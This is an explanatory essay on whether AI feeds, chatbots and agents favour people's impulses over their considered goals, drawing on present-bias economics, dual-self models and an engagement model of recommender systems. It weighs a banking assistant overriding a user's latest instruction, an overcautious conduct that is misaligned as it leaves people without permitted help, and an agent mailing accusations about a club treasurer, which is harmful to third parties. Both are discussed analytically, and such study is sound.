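# Whether AI Systems Serve People's Impulses at the Expense of Their Considered Goals

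## What it means for an AI to serve one part of a person

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, which is difficult when one person wants two incompatible things. Suppose a woman tells the AI assistant in her banking app over breakfast to block any online purchase above £50 for the rest of the month, because she is saving for a deposit on a flat and knows she tends to buy on impulse. At 11:30 that night, she tells it to lift the limit so she can buy a £180 coat. She is sober, she understands the request, and the money is hers. The assistant can follow either her earlier instruction or her current one.

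Alignment is a relation between an AI and whoever it is aligned with. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) count four parties to it: the AI, its users, its developers and society at large. Familiar disputes are between these parties, as when a user wants help with a fraud. In the coat example, the conflict is within one person.

On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human ratings, called an AI aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". His definition covers motive but not skill, so an assistant that books the wrong train is still aligned if it was trying to book the right one. The definition doesn't settle how an aligned assistant would handle the coat, since an assistant that lifts the limit is trying to do what she wants, and so is one that stalls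 and reminds her about the flat. Christiano has said that "want" is the harder word to make precise, and that he has some idealised sense of it in mind. Whether an aligned assistant would lift the limit depends on which idealised sense he means.

Other definitions have the same problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow a definition that counts an AI agent as aligned with users if it benefits them "when they ask to be benefitted, in the way they expect to be benefitted", but the woman asked twice and expected opposite things. Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish an AI that acts as a proxy, copying its user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk the developer has largely fixed in advance. A proxy for this user would need a way to determine which of her attitudes to copy.

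An AI's pattern of behavior matters more than its answer on any one night. An AI is *asymmetrically aligned* with a person if it reliably advances one part of her motivation, such as her impulses, and neglects or works against the other parts. An assistant that lifts every limit at night and never mentions the flat is asymmetrically aligned with her, even though it obeys every order she gives. One can go further and treat her as a *plural principal*, meaning several parties with different aims, any of whom the AI might be serving.

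### Kinds of preference

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Instructions are the obvious place to start, but here the person has given two that conflict. Software usually follows the latest one. This gives control of the account to the person's most recent mood, even though the rule looks neutral.

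The late-night request expresses a *momentary want*, or impulsive want, which is what a person is moved to choose now, before weighing it against her other aims. The term is neutral, since many momentary wants are harmless and some are wise.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does, on the assumption that people choose what they want. On this view, if she buys the coat, she preferred it. But she also set the limit, which supports the reading that she prefers to stay within it, so the conclusion depends on which acts the observer has data on. A shopping app may hold records of two hundred purchases and none of the limits she has set elsewhere. More generally, Gabriel argues that many different goals could explain any given behaviour, so an observer has to make assumptions about how rational people are before inferring anything. He also points out that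 people choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or severely discount the future.

Asking her avoids some of this. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants. At breakfast she says she wants the flat, and at night she may well say the coat, so her stated preferences, like her purchases, can change with the time of day. An *ideal preference* is, more narrowly, what a person says she would like herself to choose, as opposed to what she usually chooses. She could report it even at half past eleven, when she is about to buy the coat ("I'd like to be someone who closes the tab"). Work on recommender systems, the software that selects posts, videos or products for each user, uses the term in this sense. Gabriel's abstract uses "ideal preferences" differently, to mean what a person would want if she were rational and informed. The two can differ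 because a person's idea of who she'd like to be can rest on poor information.

A *considered preference* is what a person endorses after reflection, with relevant information and away from immediate temptation. Hers could favour buying the coat, even though she is saving for the flat. If her old coat leaks, this one is half price, and spending £180 delays the deposit by less than a week, she might decide on a quiet Sunday that the breakfast rule was too rigid. Gabriel's informed preferences are a similar idea, and he notes that serving them requires someone to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. He adds that a fully informed, logical person can still want something self-destructive, since information and logic don't by themselves determine anyone's goals.

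*Welfare* is what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. An assistant that served her welfare might side with neither of her orders. If buying a flat would ruin her finances, the assistant would have a reason to question the savings plan as well as the coat. Since autonomy is on the list, overruling her itself reduces her welfare, and any benefit would have to outweigh that loss.

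### Present bias

Economists have a compact account of how one person comes to give two opposite orders in a day. *Present bias* is extra weight on immediate rewards, which makes a person reverse an earlier plan when the moment comes. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of research on decisions that play out over time, write it as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\delta u_{t+1} + \beta\delta^2 u_{t+2} + \beta\delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots$$

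Here $u_t$ is the satisfaction a person gets in period $t$, and $U_t$ is the total value of a course of action as she sees it at time $t$. The factor $\delta$ represents ordinary patience and compounds with each period of waiting. The factor $\beta$ multiplies all future satisfaction once, however far off it is. Both factors lie between 0 and 1. When $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, under which the passage of time alone never changes a person's plan. Economists call the version with $\beta$ below 1 quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

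With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, a person offered 6 units of satisfaction today or 10 tomorrow takes the 6, because the 10 lies in the future and counts for half, or 5. If the same offer is made a day ahead, so that the 6 would come tomorrow and the 10 the day after, both rewards lie in the future and count for half. The comparison is then 3 against 5, and the person prefers the 10. The rewards and the one-day delay between them are the same in both cases. With these values of $\beta$ and $\delta$, any smaller reward worth between 5 and 10 produces the same reversal.

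Experiments have found reversals of this kind. Laibson (2018) describes two in the lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*. In one, 74% of people choosing a snack for the following week picked fruit, while 70% of those choosing for the same day picked chocolate. In the other, 66% of people choosing a film for that evening picked something light over something serious, but 29% did when choosing for two weeks ahead.

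A $\beta$ of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but how realistic it is depends on the temptation. Laibson and several co-authors offered very thirsty people some juice now or twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the smaller amount now. When the researchers delayed both options by twenty minutes, 30% chose the smaller amount. They estimated that a five-minute delay halved the juice's value. Another team estimated a $\beta$ of 0.927 for a tedious work task. Someone with that value would wait for the 10 unless the immediate reward was worth more than about 9.3, so a bias of that size would change only close decisions. Ericson and Laibson list how long "now" lasts among the field's open questions.

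The breakfast limit is a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which a person limits her later choices or makes some of them harder. Economists would call the woman at least partly "sophisticated" because she foresees that she will change her mind. "Naive" people expect to carry out their plans, so they see no reason to bind themselves. In an experiment by the economist Anastassia Fedyk that Laibson cites, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.82. Participants estimated other people's $\beta$ at 0.87, close to the truth, and their own at 1.03, which implies that they thought they had no present bias.

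Reversing a choice doesn't necessarily mean making a mistake. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused preferences" because "bias" implies a mistake. A person may sensibly take 6 today if there's a fair chance that the promised 10 will never arrive. The woman hadn't seen the coat at breakfast, so she might have changed her mind because she learned something, in which case the formula would describe her incorrectly.

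### Two selves

In the formula, a person is a sequence of selves, one per period, who disagree. In dual-self models, an impulsive self and a forward-looking self instead share control of one person's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling called the study of such struggles "egonomics". In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) describes smokers and dieters as divided in this way. A smoker has one self that wants clean lungs and another that adores tobacco. The first may be in control most of the time, but the second needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. People therefore manage themselves with tricks they might use on somebody else, such as putting the alarm clock across the room (Schelling, 1980).

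Ordinary changes of mood don't count as this kind of conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with a hotel room. A traveller who knows he'll want to watch the late movie normally makes sure the room has a television, but a traveller in conflict with himself asks for a room without one because he knows he'll want to watch. By that test, the woman with the coat is in conflict, since she set the limit because she expected to want things like the coat. If she had set it to guard against card theft, lifting it at night would be routine.

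Schelling also asked how a helper should decide which side to take when someone asks now to have his later wishes frustrated. He thought that many cases were easy. We may give in when a drunk friend asks for his car keys, but we feel guilty about it and feel answerable to the sober man who will want an explanation tomorrow. But Schelling warned that he wrote about these matters only when awake, so his account left out the self who would rather stay in bed. He also declined to say whether people really have two selves, and claimed only that they act as if they do.

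Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, turned the idea into a formal model by treating a person as an organisation with one *planner* and a series of *doers*, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and gets satisfaction only from that spending, while the planner's satisfaction depends on how all the doers fare. The doers share a single lifetime budget, so whatever one spends is unavailable to the rest. The planner is therefore like an employer whose staff have interests of their own. The model can explain behaviour that would be puzzling in someone with a single set of preferences. For example, Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest for many years, attracted customers who could have earned interest in an ordinary account. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these customers gave up the interest in return for help with self-control.

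Shefrin and Thaler argue that binding oneself is rational only if the earlier preference is in some sense the right one, and that this judgement has to come from outside the description of the reversal. One man prefers fish for dinner when he shops at three in the afternoon, but knows he will always prefer meat by dinner time. The reversal gives him no reason to buy one over the other, because it doesn't make his afternoon taste better than his evening one. Another man always orders too much at dinner because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, and he recognises this as an error. He has a reason to order by telephone at three. An assistant that enforces the breakfast limit also relies on a judgement that the earlier preference is the right one.

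Many writers now use the labels "system 1", for fast and automatic responses, and "system 2", for slow deliberation. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019), a paper on how software might infer people's goals from their behaviour, gives the example of a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 scores the donut 1 and the kale 0, while system 2 scores the donut −1 and the kale 1. Overriding system 1 takes effort, which subtracts $\psi$ from the value of the choice for each point that system 1 gives up. Kale is then worth $1 - \psi$ and the donut −1, so the dieter eats kale only if $\psi$ is 2 or less. For a snack to be eaten tomorrow, system 1 discounts the donut more heavily than system 2 discounts the benefits of the diet, so overriding system 1 takes less effort. If system 1 halves the value of anything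 a day away and system 2 doesn't discount at all, the dieter chooses kale for tomorrow if $\psi$ is 4 or less. A dieter with $\psi = 3$ therefore eats the donut today and signs up for kale tomorrow.

The two systems in such a model are labels for terms in an equation, not parts of the brain, and Peysakhovich says explicitly that he is not positing little people who fight inside anyone's head. He also notes that the model clearly shows whether an intervention helps the dieter only if one has already decided that system 2's scores represent the person's true interests.

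Some economists model temptation without assuming a second self. In the models that Ericson and Laibson describe, a person has one consistent set of preferences, but an available temptation makes her worse off even when she resists it. She would rather have exercise as her only option than have a choice between exercise and a nap, even though she would exercise either way. If these models describe the woman with the coat, an assistant that asks each night whether she would like the limit lifted makes her worse off even on the nights she says no.

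### Desires about desires

The economic models divide a person mainly by time. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, divided a person by levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt's main example was two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants a different desire to move him to act, so when he takes the drug he is in a sense acting against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. Someone who saw only what the two men did might see no difference between them. The woman with the coat can be divided this way at a single moment, since at half past eleven she can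 want the coat and also want not to be ruled by wanting it. If she is happy to be an impulsive shopper, no second-order desire opposes the purchase. Whether a second-order desire has any authority over a first-order one is a separate dispute.

### Which moment supplies the signal

The systems that many people use every day learn from records of what people did or judged at particular moments. A social media feed is the simpler case. When someone opens the app, a program gathers hundreds or thousands of candidate posts. For each post, a statistical model estimates the chances that the user will click on it, watch it to the end, like it or share it. The program multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It then records what the user does, and the company trains the next version of the model on that record. Clicks,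 session length, return visits and other measures of use are called *engagement*. Some companies add survey answers, but these are much scarcer, so nearly all of the signal comes from the seconds in which a person is deciding whether to keep scrolling.

Chatbots get theirs in another way. A developer first trains a language model to predict text. People then read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$, such that

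$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also train on the judgements of other AI models and on automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs, but there is no automatic check for whether to lift a spending limit.

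The rater is often a paid contractor who reads a stranger's request and may have written instructions to consider what would really help. That makes the rating more reflective than a click. A rating from users themselves, through a thumbs-up button under the answer, is closer to a click. Both kinds of rating normally arrive within minutes of the answer, before it has had any consequences. If the assistant lifts the limit and the woman presses thumbs-up at about 11.31 p.m., she does so some days before the coat is delivered and several weeks before she next checks her savings for the flat.

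## The argument that AI sides with impulse by default

A click, a rating and a prompt each record what one person wanted at one moment. If AI systems run on such records, they may advance people's momentary wants at the cost of their considered preferences, even when nobody intends it. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A person's parts conflict: what she wants now can differ from what she would endorse on reflection.
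2. AI systems learn from, and obey, whichever part of her is acting.
3. The part that is acting is often the impulsive one.
4. Capable AI removes the delay and effort that used to check her impulses.
5. Therefore an AI that serves her faithfully can strengthen her against her own goals.

The experiments on snacks, films and juice support premise 1, at least for some people and some temptations. Premise 2 combines learning from a user with following her instructions, and a system can do one without much of the other. A social media feed learns from its user but takes few instructions from her. The banking assistant follows instructions, but it may have been trained on ratings from contractors who were calm and thinking about a stranger. Impulses affect the feed through its training data and the assistant through the prompt, so a developer who blocks one route does not thereby block the other.

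*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a paper on how users and recommender systems respond to each other, describes the first route. People can spend a lot of time on content with little long-term value for them, and so unintentionally signal that they want more of it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect one-sidedness. People hold several layers of preference at once, and a designer who collapses them into one objective will favour whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimise. A tap on a screen is easier to observe than a plan to buy a flat. But the easiest signal doesn't always come from an impulse. The same paper describes someone who earns money to support a family but whose growing workload then undermines that commitment. An assistant that measured success by finished tasks would help this person work overtime,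 which few people would call an impulse. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support the conclusion that AI will be one-sided, but premise 3 is needed to conclude that it will favour impulse.

### Three claims of different strength

The weakest conclusion from this argument is that AI can be one-sided. It requires only premise 1 and a single system that follows one part of a person, such as a badly built shopping app. It leaves open which part such systems favour and how common they are.

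The disputed claim is that *AI is one-sided by default*. It depends on premises 1 to 3, and premises 2 and 3 must hold generally for systems that developers build and people use in the ordinary way. Exceptions don't refute it, since a default is what happens when nobody takes steps to prevent it. The claim doesn't depend on premise 4, which supports the further claim that the harm grows as the systems become more capable. Someone could accept that feeds favour impulse today and still doubt that more capable agents will increase the harm.

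The claim that *AI can only be one-sided* needs a premise that isn't on the list, namely that no signal, instruction or design could ever make an AI take the other parts of a person into account. That is hard to believe, because people have built systems that do it. *InnerPond* (2026) presents an introspection tool in which separate AI agents speak for different facets of one user. When an agent closely matched the user's existing self-image, it sometimes reinforced a tentative or limiting idea of who she was, and the tool's designers warn that agents which yield too readily lose credibility as distinct perspectives. These problems make it difficult to represent several sides well, but they don't show that it is impossible.

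Users also have some power over a system that learns from them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models a user whose reflective "system 2" decides whether to engage and whose impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. Because the feed's algorithm adapts to the behaviour it observes, system 2 can train it by committing to a pattern of engagement, provided that system 2 plans far enough ahead.

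InnerPond only has to talk, but an agent that holds the credit card must either buy the coat or not, and either choice goes against one of the woman's two orders. In that limited sense, every act is one-sided. But asymmetric alignment is a pattern across many acts, and an assistant that allowed some late purchases and held back others, depending on what she had told it about her plans, wouldn't show that pattern.

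### Whichever self holds the prompt

Michael Schrage's working paper *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (MIT Sloan School of Management, August 2026) develops the part of premise 2 that concerns obedience. It describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who is still working past midnight before an earnings call, with seventeen recommendations from AI agents waiting. The CFO clears the queue, mostly by approving, and goes to bed. Schrage asks whether the approvals came from the version of the CFO who set the quarter's priorities or the exhausted one who wanted the queue empty.

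Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. Classical theory treats the principal as a single party, and the danger is that the agent will pursue its own interests. Schrage argues that even a completely loyal agent can work for the wrong party, since one person contains several possible principals and the agent "allies with whichever self holds the prompt". In effect, he adds to Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers an outside agent that obeys whichever of them is giving it instructions.

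Schrage thinks this matters more for agents than for other kinds of AI. A predictive system forecasts a person's behavior, and a generative one proposes things she might do. An agent acts, so each task she delegates to it is done on behalf of one of her selves. In his view, somebody always assigns the agent to one of those selves, either by default or through standing instructions that the person has thought about in advance.

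For Schrage's purposes, a self exists to the extent that it can bind the others, so the midnight self is real because it overrides what the morning self decided. This test is practical, since an agent's records would contain the override, but it recognizes selves too easily. If the CFO reads a new sales report at midnight and sensibly drops a plan from the morning, that is an override too. Schrage wants to separate thoughtful revisions from thoughtless ones, but this test can't do that because both are overrides.

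Obeying the prompt doesn't by itself favour impulse either. The woman with the coat also gave the assistant instructions at breakfast, and it followed them. An agent that always follows the latest instruction helps her plan in the morning and shop at night. But impulse can gain an advantage because some acts are harder to undo than others. At night she can lift a limit that she set in the morning, but in the morning she can't unsend a message, and returning a coat takes a trip to the post office. An impulse of that kind has to prevail only once, which is why Schelling's smoker is in trouble even if his better self is usually in control.

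Obeying both selves equally can also help the planner. If she tells the assistant at breakfast to move her savings into a fixed-term account, she can't get at the money at 11:30. Equal obedience therefore favours whichever self takes the action that is harder to undo. A person who rarely commits herself in advance will lose more from it than one who often does.

Schrage also gives a reason why the tired self might make more of the decisions than it used to. Agents produce work faster than people can review it, a burden that Addy Osmani of Google calls the "orchestration tax". If a company's agents send twenty recommendations where a human team would have sent three, people will do more of the reviewing late and in a hurry. In that case the AI would be helping to make premise 3 true.

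The CFO is an illustration, and a less worrying explanation also fits. Schrage concedes that someone who accepts nearly everything may be an expert who trusts a well-tuned agent. His paper reports no data on how people use agents, and he says it uses the vocabulary of game theory without the mathematics. He also predicts that people who use agents to bypass deliberation will report rising satisfaction and productivity, and that both gains will be real. If so, user satisfaction is not evidence against his claim, which becomes hard to refute by any ordinary measure of whether a product works. He therefore proposes his own measures, but someone would still have to show that they track a loss people care about.

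### What one instruction can start

Most impulses used to be harder to act on because somebody had to do the work. Schrage argues that the market now rewards "frictionless delegation", in which software infers a person's preference and carries out the task before they have deliberated.

A man who has just lost an argument with the treasurer of his son's football club might tell his AI agent, at ten at night, to write to every parent about how the treasurer has handled the money. With access to his email, the agent could search four years of messages, put together a timeline, attach the receipts and write to thirty families within minutes. Doing this by hand would have taken him most of the night, and he might have thought better of it partway through. If he regrets the messages in the morning, he can't take them back, even if he apologises.

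Most of the harm in this case falls on the treasurer, who never asked the agent for anything. A rule against fraud or threats won't protect him if every sentence in the message is true. Angry people could send a text with one tap before agents existed, but an agent also supplies the research, the attachments and the mailing list.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% by October. In that setting, about a third of the time, a short instruction was enough to complete work that would take a skilled person most of a working day. Research at an AI company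 is very different from family quarrels and late-night shopping, and TechRadar adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial correction. An agent that fails partway through sending an angry letter to a mailing list may do more damage than one that finishes.

Tests outside the company suggest rapid growth too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each one, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this figure has doubled every 89 days since 2024. The measure has critics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes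 to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that forecasts from such charts overstate, by a large and growing margin, how long a task AI can handle in real research. This is a good reason to rely on the OpenAI figures, which come from real work. Those figures are high enough to support premise 4, which requires only that agents can finish in minutes a task that would have taken a person long enough to cool down.

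Skill at carrying out orders may also be growing faster than judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the same gap exists in private life, agents will get good at carrying out the football father's order before they get good at recognising that he will regret it. METR's tasks came from AI research, so they can't show whether the gap exists there too.

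Friction holds back good intentions as well as bad ones, which is a larger problem for premise 4. The economists' formula for present bias can represent both effects. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$ again, everything in the future counts for half. Suppose a temptation gives her 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm later. She values it at $6 - 5 = 1$ and gives in. If giving in also takes 2 units of effort now, she values it at $-1$ and doesn't bother. An agent that removes the effort leaves her worse off by 4, since on reflection she values the temptation at $6 - 10 = -4$.

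Now suppose she has a chore, such as switching to a cheaper energy supplier, that takes 6 units of effort now and saves her 10 later. She sees $-6 + 5 = -1$ and puts it off, although on reflection the chore is worth 4. An agent that cuts the effort to 1 gets the chore done and leaves her better off by 9. In these two examples, the help with the chore is worth more than twice what she loses to the temptation. The numbers are arbitrary, and others would reverse the result, but in general premise 4 leads to the conclusion only if the effort that agents remove was mostly protecting people from temptation. That is plausible for an agent that shops, but much less so for one that fills in tax returns.

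### A platform that wants its users to be happy

A feed can favour users' impulses even when the company running it isn't trying to sell more of their attention to advertisers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. Such a platform is like a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. He concludes that his guests want more, while some of them are hoping he will put the bowl somewhere else.

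The model has one user and a stream of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. The symbols are:

- $v$, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- $W$, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the time one item takes;
- $q$, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more, which the authors call the content's span;
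- $p$, the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which they call its *moreishness*;
- $S$, the net utility of a whole visit to system 2;
- $T$, the length of the visit in items, which serves as the measure of engagement.

Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item lacks that appeal.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. The user consumes one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, so the expected number of items is

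$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

Each gives her a net gain of $v - W$. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She stays for at least one more item with probability $p$, for at least two more with probability $p^2$ and so on, which adds

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

items on average. System 2 gets nothing from these, and each costs $W$ in time she could have spent elsewhere. The two phases together give

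$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\ 0\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expected, or average, value. The first formula has a floor of zero because system 2 also decides whether to open the app. If a visit would leave her worse off on average, she stays away, and then $T$ is zero as well.

Let $W = 1$ and $v = 2$, so that every item she wants is worth 1 more than the alternative.

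| Moreishness $p$ | Span $q$ | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

When $p = 0$, system 1 never interferes, and the user consumes 5 items and gains 5 units. At $p = 0.8$, she consumes an average of 4 more items after she has had enough, which reduces her net gain to 1. At $p = 5/6$, she consumes an average of 5 more, and her net gain is zero. If the platform makes its content any more moreish than that, she quits.

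The platform would see only the session lengths. As it adjusted the content, engagement would rise from 5 to 10 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users. They prove that the pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. As long as a visit is worth something to the user, raising $p$ makes it longer, so if the platform can change only moreishness, the longest sessions are worth nothing to her.

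The last row of the table shows why a well-meaning platform can't easily avoid this. In that row, the content never appeals to system 1 but holds system 2's interest for longer. The session again lasts 10 items, but it is worth 10. Neither the platform nor an outsider with no stake in its profits could tell this user from the one who gained nothing by looking only at session length. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reordered the feed using only the user's activity would also end up promoting whatever kept her there. They accept that profit may be a large part of the problem in practice, but the argument that AI sides with impulse by default doesn't depend on it.

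The model also makes premise 3 more precise. At $p = 0.8$, 4 of every 9 items in the platform's records come from time the user didn't want to spend, and the records don't show which 4. Impulse can supply a large part of the data even if she doesn't act on it for most of the day, because she generates extra records when she can't stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues also model lost friction. They treat autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, as a rise in $p$ because it makes system 2 less likely to regain control between videos. If autoplay raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and the videos stay the same, the user loses 3 of her 4 units of utility, while her sessions on the platform become 50% longer.

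A wider choice of videos can have a similar effect. If each of ten thumbnails has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. More options also give system 2 something better to pick. When the model includes a choice of videos, a platform that maximises engagement tends to offer more options than is best for the user, although in one constructed case it offers too few.

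### When some appeal to impulse helps

In the rows of the table where $q$ is 0.8, moreishness does only harm, because nothing else changes with it. But real content often becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. A lecturer who tells good jokes is harder to stop watching, and the students may also learn more. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider such content.

Let $z$ be a dial that the platform can turn from 0 to just under 1, with $p = z$ and $v = 2 + 0.8z$. Keep $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. As long as the user visits, her expected utility is

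$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{1 + 0.8z}{0.2} - \frac{z}{1-z} = 5 + 4z - \frac{z}{1-z}$$

At $z = 0$ this is 5. At $z = 0.5$ it reaches its maximum, $5 + 2 - 1 = 6$. Beyond that point, raising $z$ adds less value for her than the unwanted items take away. Engagement keeps rising until her utility reaches zero at $z \approx 0.9$, where the average session lasts between 13 and 14 items.

So the best content for this user appeals to her impulsive self half the time. A platform that removed all such appeal would leave her with 5 instead of 6. The benefit depends on how quickly value rises with moreishness. With these settings, some appeal to impulse helps if $v$ rises by more than 0.2 over the dial's full range, and here it rises by 0.8. If it rose by only 0.1, the platform should leave the dial at zero.

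The example also supports the claim that harm grows with capability, but for a different reason from premise 4. Suppose the platform starts at $z = 0$ and searches for content that produces longer sessions. A crude search that only reaches 0.5 benefits the user, while a thorough search continues to 0.9 and leaves her with no benefit. Because the same objective is harmless in a weak system but harmful in a strong one, a company could get good results from targeting engagement early on and be wrong to rely on it later.

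But engagement can also diverge from welfare where impulse plays no role. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that maximises utility, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. They give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With $p = 0$, a user watches 10 items for a utility of 3 if $v = 1.3$ and $q = 0.9$, but 5 items for a utility of 5 if $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$. In the first case the platform wastes her time, but impulse is not to blame, because system 2 is in control throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

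The model may understate the harm to users because it assumes that system 2 can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth, including the time that system 1 will add. This is why the user never ends up below zero on average. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9, with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$ as in the table, but the user believes $p$ is 0.8. She expects a utility of 1 and opens the app. Her average session then lasts 14 items and leaves her at $-4$, and she doesn't quit until she learns better. People like the participants in Fedyk's experiment, who saw other people's present bias but not their own, could easily make this mistake. The model also leaves out habit. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person will enjoy later.

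The mathematics applies most directly to feeds. An assistant that buys a coat and stops has no session to prolong, so the argument against agents has to be that they obey impulsive requests and remove the effort and delay that might have led people to reconsider. Schrage leaves formal models of both for later work.

Every utility in the table is system 2's. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the long-run self's preferences are the person's actual ones, and they treat system 1's as an obstacle to them. The result changes if pleasure in the moment also counts. In the session of 10 items at $p = 5/6$, the user spends the second half on things that appeal to her impulsive self. If her enjoyment of each of those 5 items were worth 1, it would make up for her time, and the visit would be worth 5, the same as the visit with no appeal to impulse.

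## The case for serving what people choose in the moment

Kleinberg and colleagues counted only the long-run self's preferences. Someone who rejects that choice can argue that what an adult asks for now is what she wants, and that neither an assistant nor its developer should second-guess the request. The argument covers only requests whose downsides fall mainly on the person making them, so it does not apply to the football father.

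### Changing one's mind

Adults may change their minds without proving that the change is an improvement, and people who work for them normally act on the latest instruction. If a customer tells a bank clerk on Monday that she is saving up, then asks on Tuesday to withdraw £180, the clerk hands over the money. An assistant that holds the woman with the coat to the limit she set at breakfast is choosing her earlier instruction over her latest one, even though she is telling it at 11:30 not to.

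The custom has practical reasons. A later instruction often rests on more information. The woman is also there at 11:30 to explain what she means, while the assistant can only interpret what she said that morning. If it is wrong to obey her, she can return the coat and set a stricter limit next month, whereas a wrong refusal leaves her stuck with the software's judgement.

But she did give permission when she set the limit, which was an instruction about how to treat her later instructions. An assistant that lifts it on request is therefore also choosing one of her instructions over another. The argument from authority is much stronger where she never set a limit. If the app blocked the payment merely because it inferred from her savings that she would regret the coat, it would be overruling the only instruction she had given.

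### The self beneath the errors

When a person's choices are inconsistent, behavioural economists typically treat some of them as mistakes. They then try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and they count that, rather than the actual choice, as what the person wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method assumes a consistent chooser, the "inner rational agent", trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no psychological evidence that people contain such an agent.

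In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than double, so the two figures look inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than after lunch. Hunger on the day of ordering is no reason to eat differently next week, but this doesn't establish that workers should have ordered an apple rather than a Mars bar.

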